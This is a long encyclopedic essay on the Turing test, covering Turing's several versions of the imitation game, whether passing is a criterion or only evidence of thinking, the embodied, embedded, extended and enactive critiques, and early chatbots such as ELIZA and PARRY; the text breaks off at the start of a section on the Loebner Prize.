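# The Turing test as a pass-fail line or a rule of thumb, and the embodied, embedded, extended and enactive critiques of it

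## The imitation game and the four claims about cognition

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can think, or at least pass for something that does. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and has to work out which is which. Philosophers and engineers have argued ever since about whether any machine could do well at the game and what doing well would prove.

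The second argument became more pressing once large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue text, and usually trained further to converse) began to fool interrogators. One group of critics objects to testing by typed conversation because they think cognition depends on a body, on surroundings and tools, or on being alive, all of which such a conversation leaves out. Their positions share the label 4E cognition, for embodied, embedded, extended and enactive. These are four different claims, with different implications for whether a machine can think.

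### One round of the game

The interrogator sits in a separate room and knows the witnesses only as X and Y. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested linking the rooms by teleprinter so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear either witness but may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a small chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness declines to write the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. It takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Slow arithmetic and occasional mistakes would help a machine pass for a person.

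The machine tries to make the interrogator mistake it for the human. The human witness tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth, though typing "I am the human" does not help because the machine can type the same. Witnesses may boast about their looks or strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. At the end, the interrogator must say which witness, X or Y, is the human and which is the machine.

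An interrogator who guesses between two answers will be wrong half the time, so one wrong identification is weak evidence and a serious test needs many rounds. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that Turing did not fix how many rounds there should be, how long each should last, or how to score them. Some commentators take their pass mark from a forecast in Turing's paper that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. On their rule, a machine passes if interrogators are wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. Other commentators require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. A machine that interrogators identify correctly two times in three passes by the first rule and fails by the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's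 *The Turing Test*, the time limit and the success rate are adjustable, and Turing fixed them only for the forecast.

### What a pass could mean

Suppose that a machine passes, by whatever mark. There are at least four things one might take this to establish.

Passing the Turing test could define thinking, so that thinking is just the ability to pass. It could be a sufficient condition, so that whatever passes thinks, though some thinking things may fail. It could be a necessary condition, so that whatever fails does not think, though a pass leaves the matter open. Or it could be evidence, so that a pass raises confidence that the machine thinks, by a little or a lot, and a failure lowers it.

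Different counterexamples would refute different readings. An unthinking machine that passes would refute only the claim that passing is sufficient for thinking, and a thinking machine that fails would refute only the claim that passing is necessary. A thinking machine that fails is easy to imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine with moral scruples about lying, which the interrogator could expose by asking whether it was a machine. Either counterexample would refute the definition, but a pass could still be evidence of thinking, since good evidence is sometimes misleading.

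Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person's and so play the imitation game badly. This did not worry him, because the problem would not arise for a machine that played well. Proudfoot therefore takes a pass to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and so not a definition of it. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti have held nearly the opposite, that a pass is necessary but not sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours treating a pass as evidence. How much evidence it provides depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the interrogator and the human witness, and the number of separate sessions.

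Readers disagree about why Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. Proudfoot distinguishes three answers. The behaviourist answer is that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, so passing the test comes close to being the definition of thinking. The inductive answer is that success in the game is a sign that the machine can imitate, or perhaps duplicate, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. Proudfoot's own answer is that a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinking thing. On this view, the interrogator's reaction helps make it true that the machine thinks, rather than just being evidence of an existing fact.

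Two words will be useful for the main division here. A criterion is a condition that settles the question: whatever meets it counts as thinking. A heuristic is a guide to inquiry, or a source of evidence, that other evidence can outweigh. (Some philosophers use "criterion" more loosely, for a condition that normally suffices but that further facts can overturn. Turing used the word as well, without defining it.)

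A heuristic can turn into a criterion without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a nursery sends children home when their temperature reaches 38 °C. In a made-up group of 1,000 children, 100 have an infection. Of those, 60 have a temperature of 38 or more, as do 27 of the 900 healthy children. A reading of 38 or more therefore raises the chance that a child is infected from 10 per cent to 69 per cent (60 out of 87), and a lower reading reduces it to about 4 per cent. Used this way, the thermometer is a good heuristic. But the nursery has to either send a child home or let them stay, so it needs a cutoff. A child at 38.0 goes home and a child at 37.9 stays, though there is hardly any difference between them. Before long, staff and parents talk as if being ill meant having a temperature of 38 or more, and some parents give paracetamol at breakfast to keep the reading below that.

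The same reading can also lose its value while the line stays put. If 270 of the healthy children reach 38 degrees because they have been running about on a hot day, a reading over the line means only an 18 per cent chance of infection. What matters is how much more often the reading turns up in infected children than in healthy ones. For the imitation game, the corresponding rule of probability is:

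odds that it thinks, after a pass = odds before × (chance that a thinking thing passes ÷ chance that an unthinking thing passes)

Nobody knows the numbers to put into this formula, but it shows that a pass is strong evidence only as long as unthinking things rarely pass. They may pass more often as engineers get better at building machines for the game.

### The four claims

Turing thought the typed channel had the merit of drawing a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. The 4E theorists doubt that this line exists. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, trace the label to academic meetings in 2006 and 2007. They say 4E theorists all oppose the idea that cognition (perceiving, remembering, reasoning, understanding language and so on) is mainly a matter of what goes on in the head.

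An important question is whether something is part of cognition or only a cause of it. Newen and Gallagher explain the difference by comparing a car's motor with its fuel. The motor is part of what makes it a car, while the fuel makes it go, and a car with an empty tank is still a car. They also illustrate all four claims with a blind person finding the way with a white cane.

The embodied claim is that cognition depends on having a body with particular senses and movements. For example, if a cane user's arm became shorter, they would have to learn to use the cane again. The strong form of the claim is that some cognition includes bodily processes outside the brain. The weak form is only that some cognition includes brain processes that typically serve sensing and moving, such as those in the foot area, which becomes active when someone hears the word "kick". No single work founded the embodied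 claim, but *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, was an influential early statement of it.

The embedded claim is that cognition relies on its physical and social surroundings, which are causes that contribute to cognition but are not part of it. For example, raised markings at a street crossing help a walker navigate, and pen and paper help with long multiplication. This claim, too, grew out of work by many people from the 1980s onward.

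The extended claim is that some parts of cognition lie outside the body, so the cane is as much a part of how the walker navigates as the arm is. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed that something in the world is part of a cognitive process if it does a job that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head. By this test, the skin and skull are not a principled boundary for cognition, and a notebook can hold a person's beliefs.

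The enactive claim, which also goes back to *The Embodied Mind*, is that a cognitive being brings forth its world through bodily action rather than simply taking in a world that already exists. Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) tied this claim to biology, arguing that "where there is life there is mind" and that the organisation distinctive of mind is an enriched version of the organisation of living things. On this view, cognition is what enactivists call sense-making, the activity of a being that keeps itself going and for which things are therefore good or bad.

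Newen and Gallagher use "enactive" in a milder sense than Thompson does. For them, a cognitive phenomenon is enacted if the agent's abilities or dispositions to behave are part of it. For example, the walker changes what there is to perceive and do by actively using the cane. Thompson's version poses a problem for machines, but Newen and Gallagher's definition doesn't mention life, so a capable robot might satisfy it.

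### What the claims deny

Denying that a conversational machine can think is different from denying that we can tell from conversation whether it does. Someone who holds only the second view may believe that a given machine thinks but want better grounds for saying so.

Of the four claims, only Thompson's version of the enactive one comes close to the first denial on its own. A program that answers questions does not produce and maintain itself, however well it scores in the game. According to Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, cognition requires adaptive autonomy, which means that a system must generate and sustain itself in conditions where its parts would otherwise run down, and must regulate its dealings with its surroundings accordingly. Living organisms are the standard case, but Thompson and Stapleton add that nothing in principle rules out other ways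 of realising an autonomous organisation. The requirement therefore excludes most machines but not all of them, and a machine that met it might qualify even if it could not hold a conversation.

The embodied claim is harder to place, because definitions like Newen and Gallagher's apply to one cognitive phenomenon at a time. Even if the body is part of some human thinking, it need not be part of all thinking. If it is part of all thinking, or of all understanding of language, then a machine with no body cannot think or cannot understand language, although a robot might. Without that premise, the embodied claim only raises a doubt about whether typed words can reveal the differences a body makes.

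Whether a robot has an emotion may not be a yes-or-no question. Newen and Gallagher consider whether Sophia, a robot with a human-like face that relies on a language model, could be afraid of an aggressive dog. They use a theory that characterises emotions by seven kinds of feature. Sophia could have four of them: the tendency to flee or freeze, the facial expression, the judgement that the dog is dangerous, and a visual system that picks out the dog as the thing feared. It lacks bodily arousal and the conscious experience of fear, and the seventh feature, the way company and social norms shape fear, is difficult to apply to a robot. They suggest that one could call this a new type of fear, without arousal or experience.

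The embedded claim is that people rely on their surroundings when they think. A machine may do so too, so the claim makes neither denial. At most, it is a reason to be careful when deciding how much of a good conversation to credit to the machine and how much to the circumstances, such as a cooperative interrogator.

The extended claim may favour machines. If only the job a process does matters, and not its location or material, then a machine can't be ruled out because its processes run in silicon. Thompson and Stapleton note that Andy Clark, who co-wrote *The Extended Mind*, later treated even the body as whatever fills a certain functional role, and something other than flesh could presumably fill that role.

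The "may" is needed because Clark and Chalmers were writing about people and their tools. One can apply their idea to language models in that spirit, as Noller (2025) does in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*. Noller sees a language model as part of extended human thinking and acting, and considers it a mistake to treat the model as a quasi-subject in its own right. On this view, a good conversation could be a sign of real thinking even if the machine is not the one thinking.

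Newen and Gallagher report that many theorists hold the four claims together as a fairly coherent package, but the claims do not form a single objection to the Turing test. To test for extended cognition, Clark and Chalmers take what happens in the head as the model of a cognitive process and look for things outside the head that match it. Thompson and Stapleton, who defend the enactive claim, reject that model. They hold that what happens strictly inside the head is never cognition by itself, only a contribution to a relation between a system and its environment. Critics who say that 4E cognition refutes the Turing test therefore have to say which of the four claims they mean, since an argument from the enactive claim may need a premise that a defender of the extended claim denies.

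## What Turing wrote between 1948 and 1952

Turing described a test of this kind at least four times, in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, the 1950 paper, and BBC radio programmes in 1951 and 1952. The report, *Intelligent Machinery*, was not published in his lifetime. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, the 1950 paper is best read as the successor to that report and to a 1947 talk. Most later commentators discuss only the 1950 paper. In *Machines will think*, Gonçalves (2020) complains that their "Turing test" is at best loosely related to the tests Turing described.

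| Version | Who judges | For how long | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948, chess | One rather poor chess player | A game of chess | The judge finds it hard to tell whether the opponent is a person or a machine |
| 1950, the game | One interrogator, of either sex | No limit given | The interrogator is wrong as often as when a man pretends to be a woman |
| 1950, the forecast | An average interrogator | Five minutes | No mark set; Turing predicts that the interrogator will be right at most 70 per cent of the time |
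| 1951, radio | Nobody in particular | No limit given | It is extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine is answering |
| 1952, radio | A jury of people who are not experts on machines | No limit given, but many sessions | The machine takes in a considerable proportion of the jury |

### From chess to a jury

In 1948 Turing described a test that used chess rather than conversation. It involved what he called a paper machine, a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper, doing by hand what a computer would do. Here the rules would be for playing a passable game of chess. A rather poor player sits in one room and plays an opponent in another, who is either a second poor player or the paper machine. Turing thought the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which, and said he had done a less tidy version of the experiment.

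The experiment illustrates a claim Turing had just made under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are not tempted to call it intelligent. One person, like the poor chess player in the experiment, might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, did not.

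The first game in the 1950 paper is also played only by people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The woman tries to help, while the man tries to cause a mistake, for instance by saying that his hair has nine-inch strands. Turing then asks what will happen when a machine takes the man's part, and whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

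If Turing's question is taken literally, the machine's target depends on how often men fool the interrogator. If interrogators are wrong in 40 out of 100 rounds with a man and a woman, the machine has to fool them about 40 times in 100. If men succeed only 20 times, 20 is enough. Turing gave no figures for the man and the woman, so nobody can turn his question into a percentage without running their game first.

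Turing's paper also leaves some doubt about whom the machine has to imitate. If the machine replaces the man, it has to pass for a woman, and a few commentators, such as Susan Sterrett, have read the test that way. Later in the paper, however, the machine's rival is a man. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to the paper, concludes that the machine only has to pass for a human being, and that the game between the man and the woman is used to score the machine's performance. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, called that game a red herring.

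Turing's radio versions of the test do not include the woman. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (May 1951), he imagined something like an oral examination conducted by typewriter. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, describes a jury that questions one hidden witness at a time. The jurors do this quite a number of times, and sometimes the witness really is a man, which discourages them from answering "machine" every time without proper thought. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, adds that the jurors could ask anything and that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks". Turing's examples were pausing before an answer and making spelling mistakes.

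Replacing two witnesses with one changes the task. In the 1950 game, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, can compare their answers, and has to name one as the machine, so the interrogator cannot call both human. A juror who faces only one witness can't make that comparison, and a trusting juror may call every witness human, which would help the machine.

### The forecast

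The 70 per cent figure comes from the part of the 1950 paper in which Turing set out his own beliefs before replying to objections. He believed that "in about fifty years' time", so by about 2000, it would be possible to program computers to play the game so well that after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling correctly which witness was which. These computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, which is about 125 megabytes, or half of Turing's figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer he was using had about 165,000 digits.

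Turing presented this as a prediction. The sentence begins with "I believe", and he follows it with another belief, that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Nobody treats that second belief as a rule of the game. He then argued that publishing conjectures can suggest useful lines of research and does no harm as long as they are clearly identified as conjectures.

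The figure also fits badly with the question Turing had asked earlier in the paper, which was whether the machine would do as well as a man does in the first game. An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time does better than chance, and so can still tell the witnesses apart to some extent. A machine that fooled interrogators 30 per cent of the time would fulfil the forecast, but it could do better or worse than a man, depending on how often men fool interrogators in the first game.

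Turing's predicted dates also varied. In the 1951 talk he thought it probable that by the end of the century it would be extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine was answering. Eight months later Newman asked when a machine would stand any chance with "no questions barred", and Turing replied that it would take "at least 100 years". He may have become more pessimistic, or been thinking of a harder contest than five minutes with an average interrogator.

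One passage suggests that the numbers were more than an aside. Near the end of the 1950 paper, Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting for the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves infers that the five-minute game is a valid version of the test, despite commentators' claims that it is only a prediction. Turing certainly wanted someone to do the experiment, but its purpose would be to check his forecast. Finding that a machine misleads interrogators 30 per cent of the time would not establish whether it thinks, although organisers of later contests used that figure as a pass mark.

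### The "fairly sharp line"

Just after describing the game with the man and the woman, Turing wrote that its merit is that it draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" that people have. This is the sentence that embodied critics attack. No engineer or chemist claimed to be able to make a material indistinguishable from human skin, and even if one could, Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in it to make the machine more human. The game hides the witnesses for this reason. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

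Turing returned to the point in 1952. He said the important thing was to draw a line between the properties of a brain that we want to discuss and those we do not. For example, the brain has the consistency of cold porridge, but nobody should conclude from a machine's hardness that it cannot think.

Turing's argument succeeds in showing that it would be unfair to count some physical differences against a machine. But he chose easy examples, since hardly anyone believes that skin, good looks or the texture of the brain has much to do with thinking. Using a tool, finding one's way through an unfamiliar building and noticing from someone's face that they have stopped listening are harder to classify, because people do these things with their bodies and they also seem to take intelligence. Turing did not say whether he counted such abilities as physical or intellectual.

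The line also has two possible meanings. It might separate kinds of evidence, so that the interrogator has to judge by the answers and ignore the witness's appearance. Or it might separate abilities, so that a being could have all of a person's intellectual capacities with none of the physical ones. An orchestra that auditions violinists behind a screen draws the first kind of line. The panel judges by the sound alone, and nobody infers that a violinist can do without arms. The imitation game needs only this first kind of line, and someone who holds that thinking depends on a body could accept it.

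Critics can reply that the screen at an orchestra audition still lets the panel hear the playing, which is what they are there to judge. If understanding consists partly in perceiving and acting, a typed conversation hides some of what the interrogator is there to judge, and the comparison fails. The game therefore presupposes that whatever matters about a mind can show up in typing, though not that minds can do without bodies.

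Turing seems to have known that the line was not perfectly sharp. He listed enjoying strawberries and cream among the things people say a machine will never do. He thought it would be idiotic to try to build a machine that did, but he took the inability seriously because it contributes to others, such as the difficulty of a machine and a person being friends in the way that two people can be. This physical lack leads to a social one, and an interrogator might well look for friendliness in a conversation.

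Turing made a similar concession when he estimated how much storage a machine would need. He guessed that the brain uses most of its capacity to retain visual impressions, and wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the game satisfactorily, "at any rate against a blind man". The qualification makes sense only if a sighted witness's visual experience might affect their answers in ways that the interrogator could detect and that a machine would need more storage to match.

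### Machines with bodies

Turing's 1948 report contains his most ambitious plan for a machine with a body. He suggested taking a whole man and trying to replace every part with machinery. The result would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, "handling servo-mechanisms" and some sort of electronic brain. To find things out for itself, it would have to roam the countryside, where it might seriously endanger ordinary citizens. Even then it would have no contact with food, sex or sport. Turing thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impracticable. He proposed instead to see what could be done with a brain that had more or less no body, and at most organs of sight, speech and hearing.

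He then considered what such a brain might do. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive choice, because it was the most human of the activities he listed. But as Gonçalves points out in *Can machines think?*, Turing added that this field seemed "to depend rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". He considered chess more practical.

By 1950 Turing was less worried. He proposed to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it. The machine would have no legs, so it couldn't be asked to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. He thought this need not matter much, since the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, showed that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. But Keller learned through touch, with a teacher spelling words into her hand, so her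 case leaves open whether a pupil could learn without a body.

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" ends with two suggestions about where to start in making machines intelligent. One is to start with an abstract activity such as chess. The other is to give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

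The philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio reads such passages as evidence that Turing was a precursor of embodied cognition. Copeland similarly sees the second suggestion as an early statement of what engineers now call situated AI, the attempt to build machines that act in the real world. As Copeland notes, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that AI researchers had long all but ignored this half of Turing's advice. One of Brooks's own robots, Herbert, wandered the offices of a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collecting empty drink cans.

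These passages show that Turing thought giving a machine a body might be a good way to make it think, and that in 1948 he thought it was probably the surest way. None of them implies that a body is part of thinking. In Newen and Gallagher's comparison with a car, he treated the senses and movement as fuel and never as part of the motor. They would supply the machine's education, but he gave no reason why it should still need them once it had learned to converse. In the 1951 talk he hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines a human shape, since the results would have the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers. So Cappuccio's reading is right about how Turing thought one might build a thinking machine, but it gives little support to the stronger embodied claim that a body is part of thinking.

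The doubt about languages is harder to reconcile with Turing's choice of test. If learning a language depends so much on senses and movement, conversation seems an odd test for a machine that may have neither. Turing may have changed his mind, as the remark about Keller suggests. Or he may have chosen conversation partly because it was difficult. If a machine could hardly learn to converse well without a rich education in the world, then good conversation would be strong evidence that it had had one. Language models have weakened that inference, because they learned to converse mainly from text.

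### What the game was for

Many readers have taken Turing to be a behaviourist who defined thinking as success in the game. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Turing's university, called Turing's criterion behaviourist in the early 1950s. In 1956 the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy called it a definition and praised it as operational, meaning that it defines thinking by a procedure for detecting it. Copeland quotes the philosopher Ned Block, Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French saying much the same decades later.

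The claim that Turing offered a definition of thinking is wrong. He allowed in 1950 that a machine might think and still play the game badly, and in the 1952 discussion he declined to define thinking. He said that if he had to, he could only call it a sort of buzzing inside his head. A behaviourist might instead make the weaker claim that good enough behaviour is sufficient for thinking, even if it is not necessary. Proudfoot objects that this version does not explain the design of the game. If Turing had wanted to test behaviour, he could have set the machine intellectual tasks, without a second witness or any need for the machine to deceive anyone.

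Turing's reply to Jefferson does not sound like behaviourism either. In a June 1949 lecture, Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing responded with an imaginary oral examination on Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The interrogator asks the witness, which is supposed to have written the line, whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, and doubts that the interrogator is serious.

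Turing wrote that examiners use such questions to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion". On this view, the examination reveals whether someone understands, and examiners can be wrong about it. This supports treating success in the game as evidence of thinking, as the philosopher James Moor later did. Turing also accepted that there was some mystery about consciousness, but he doubted that anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

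### The interrogator's reaction

Proudfoot's view that the interrogator's reaction helps to make it true that a machine thinks starts from the 1948 heading. She takes an "emotional concept" to be what philosophers now call a response-dependent one. Colour is a familiar candidate: on one view, to be red is to look red to normal people in normal light. Proudfoot states Turing's criterion like this:

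x thinks if, in the actual world, in an unrestricted imitation game between a computer and a human, x appears intelligent to an average interrogator.

This interpretation explains several points that puzzle other readers, including why Turing asked how often the interrogator would go wrong, and why he wanted average interrogators and jurors who were not experts on machines. It also explains how he could call the question about the game a variant of the question whether machines can think, since the interrogator's response is part of the answer to both.

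The main difficulty is that the 1948 passage is about when we *regard* something as intelligent. Our judgement of whether a stranger is honest also depends on our state of mind, but it does not follow that the stranger's honesty does. The philosopher Peter Millican takes Turing to be warning against prejudice, and Gonçalves says something similar. Proudfoot answers that Turing used "emotional" in different senses. He criticised some objections to thinking machines as purely emotional, but he said nothing in the section on intelligence to suggest that judgements of intelligence are biased. She also points out that if the temptation to see intelligence in a machine were only a source of error, it would be strange to design a game in which the machine succeeds by producing that temptation.

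That last point is good, but the example of the two observers is awkward for Proudfoot. The observer who does not consider the machine intelligent is the one who has found out how it works, and we normally trust the person who knows more. Proudfoot can say that the average interrogator sets the standard, so the expert's reaction does not count. But the average interrogator changes over time. If interrogators in ten years have learned to recognise the typical behaviour of today's machines, the same machine, running the same program, will appear intelligent now but not then. Either it will have stopped thinking, which is hard to believe, or we have to decide which decade's interrogators count, and Turing gives no guidance on that in his texts.

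Shlomo Danziger goes further than Proudfoot and holds that, for Turing, a machine is intelligent if society comes to see it as intelligent. Turing's forecast about the use of words gives this reading some support. Proudfoot objects that Turing opened the 1950 paper by calling it absurd to look for the answer to "Can machines think?" in a Gallup poll.

### A reply to Jefferson and Polanyi

Gonçalves interprets the game in light of the arguments Turing was having at the time. In October 1949 Turing took part in a Manchester seminar on the mind and the computing machine, where his opponents included the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi held that a machine can perform any art whose rules can be specified. On this view, a machine that played chess would impress nobody, because chess has such rules. Gonçalves thinks this is why Turing gave up chess as the test, and that he turned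 to conversation because Jefferson had demanded a sonnet and emphasized speech as the mark of human intelligence. The physicist Douglas Hartree had insisted that computers only follow instructions, and Gonçalves connects the long final section on learning machines with that dispute.

Gonçalves interprets the game between the man and the woman as Turing's answer to Jefferson. Jefferson had discussed the mechanical tortoises built by the scientist Grey Walter, and imagined that a real tortoise would find one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He also stressed the influence of sex hormones on behaviour. On this reading, Turing was arguing that if a man can pass for a woman in conversation without sharing her physiology, then a difference in physical make-up does not by itself prevent imitation, and a machine might manage it too.

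Gonçalves has since developed this into a reading of the whole game as a thought experiment, which nobody has to carry out. In each version, one player imitates another of a different physical kind. We already know that a man can sometimes pass for a woman. Turing had also proved that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, and he mentioned a version of the game in which it does so. After these two cases, he could ask the open question of whether a computer can imitate a person. On this reading, the changes between versions, which critics have put down to carelessness, would be deliberate.

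The strongest evidence for this history concerns Jefferson's demand for a sonnet. Turing quoted the demand in his paper, and his own copy of Jefferson's lecture has pencil marks beside it and beside a passage about Descartes's proposal to tell people from machines by talking to them. The story about Polanyi depends on combining rough notes of the seminar with a book that Polanyi published nine years later. The story about hormones is even more speculative, since Turing never mentioned the tortoise, as Gonçalves acknowledges.

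It is also hard to believe that Turing had only a thought experiment in mind, because he wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would be the real experiment, at the end of the century. An earlier passage does support Gonçalves. When Turing asked why one should not try the game straight away, he answered that the computers of the day did not matter, since he was asking whether any imaginable computer would do well.

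### The word "criterion"

Turing himself described the game as a criterion, so later readers did not impose that term on what he had offered only as a guide to inquiry. He listed the advantages of "the proposed criterion", and two pages later he wrote of "our criterion for 'thinking'". He also said that the questions about the game replace the original question, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Copeland and Proudfoot rely on this language, and both think Turing regarded success in the game as sufficient for thinking. Even Gonçalves describes the game as an empirical criterion for recognising a thinking machine if someone ever built one.

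Turing said that his criterion would be unsatisfactory only if computers turned out to be unable to do well in the game. This suggests that he meant doing well to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary. On that reading, if no computer ever did well, we would learn little about whether any of them thinks.

However, Turing described his replacement of the question "Can machines think?" as tentative. He added that "we cannot altogether abandon" the original question, because opinions would differ about whether the substitution was appropriate, and he discussed nine objections to the idea that machines can think. His student Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a smile, and sometimes a giggle. Gandy said that Turing meant it less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to persuade people to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently.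 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought Turing had suggested the game as one way to evaluate a machine and had never intended it to decide whether the machine was really intelligent. Against Gandy, Proudfoot points out that Turing had already called intelligence an emotional concept in the 1948 report. He wrote that report for the laboratory's executive committee, an unlikely audience for propaganda.

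Turing was most cautious in a 1952 radio broadcast. He said that one might call his proposal a test of whether a machine thinks, but that it would be better to avoid begging the question and to call the machines that pass "Grade A" machines. In his view, whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, though it seemed "near enough for our present purpose". If he had believed that passing settles whether a machine thinks, he would have had no reason to invent a neutral name for the machines that pass. His surviving texts do not show whether he had moved away from the view he expressed in 1950 or had been using "criterion" loosely all along.

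## From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman: how a forecast became a pass mark

The first AI researchers admired Turing's paper but did not try out his game. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) points out that McCarthy and Minsky never considered holding practical Turing tests. They used Turing's proposal to set a goal for the field that needed no judges, time limit or pass mark, which was to make machines behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving".

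Commentators soon began to call the imitation game the Turing test. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, takes the new name as a sign that they read Turing's paper as closer to an operational test than he intended. Whitby adds that Turing was always careful to write of "the game", but Turing also wrote of "our test" in 1950 and used the word "test" again on the radio in 1952. Still, a test, unlike a game, is something people pass or fail, so the new name made it natural to ask where the pass mark was.

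### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a program that could keep up a typed conversation without understanding any of it. He explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), hoping that readers would stop being impressed. The program looks for a keyword in what the user types and applies a rule attached to that keyword to turn the user's sentence into a reply.

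Suppose the user types "You are very helpful". The program reads from left to right and swaps "you" for "I", which gives "I are very helpful". Since "you" is also a keyword, the program tries the patterns listed under it. The first pattern requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The second requires only "I are", with anything before and after, so it matches, and the program splits the sentence into four pieces: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful". The first reply listed under this pattern is "What makes you think I am" followed by the fourth piece, so the program types "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next sentence of the same form will get the second reply on the list, which begins "Does it please you to believe I am". The program doesn't use the meaning of "helpful", so it would reply just as fluently to "You are very triangular".

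The cleverest-looking reply in Weizenbaum's sample conversation comes when the program has the least input to work with. After talking about a frightened father, the user types only "Bullies", which contains no keyword. In such cases the program often prints a stock phrase like "Please go on". But it also stores some earlier sentences containing the word "my", including one about a boyfriend who made the user come. It uses that sentence to print a question about whether the bullies have anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here". A reader sees a therapist connecting the boyfriend with the bullies, but the program has only reused an old sentence because it found no keyword.

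Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, and so supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks.

Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and Weizenbaum called this "a striking form of Turing's test". He did not say that ELIZA had passed. He asked how experiments could make the test more rigorous, and suggested having people believe that someone in another room was typing the replies. He thought the crucial test of understanding was whether one can draw valid conclusions from what one hears, not just keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not draw such conclusions because it discarded nearly everything the user typed.

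ELIZA's users were not playing Turing's game. They had no second witness to compare the program with, and it worked best when someone had told them to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in Turing's defence that fooling people who are not on their guard is not enough to pass the test.

The tendency to read understanding into a program's output is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that a program's magic "crumbles away" once someone explains how it works, and Turing had made a similar point in 1948 about an observer who finds out a machine's rules. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, ELIZA's users still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum told them that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, insisted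 that he leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Her wish for privacy is weaker evidence of the effect than people often claim, because someone can want privacy to write in a diary without thinking that the diary understands. But it does show that people can treat a program as a confidant while knowing what it is.

### The Loebner Prize

In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues tested PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. They gave transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients to psychiatrists, who did no better than chance at telling them apart. One explanation is that paranoid patients often give evasive or irrelevant answers, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum replied with a parody, announcing a model of infantile autism that did not respond at all and would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

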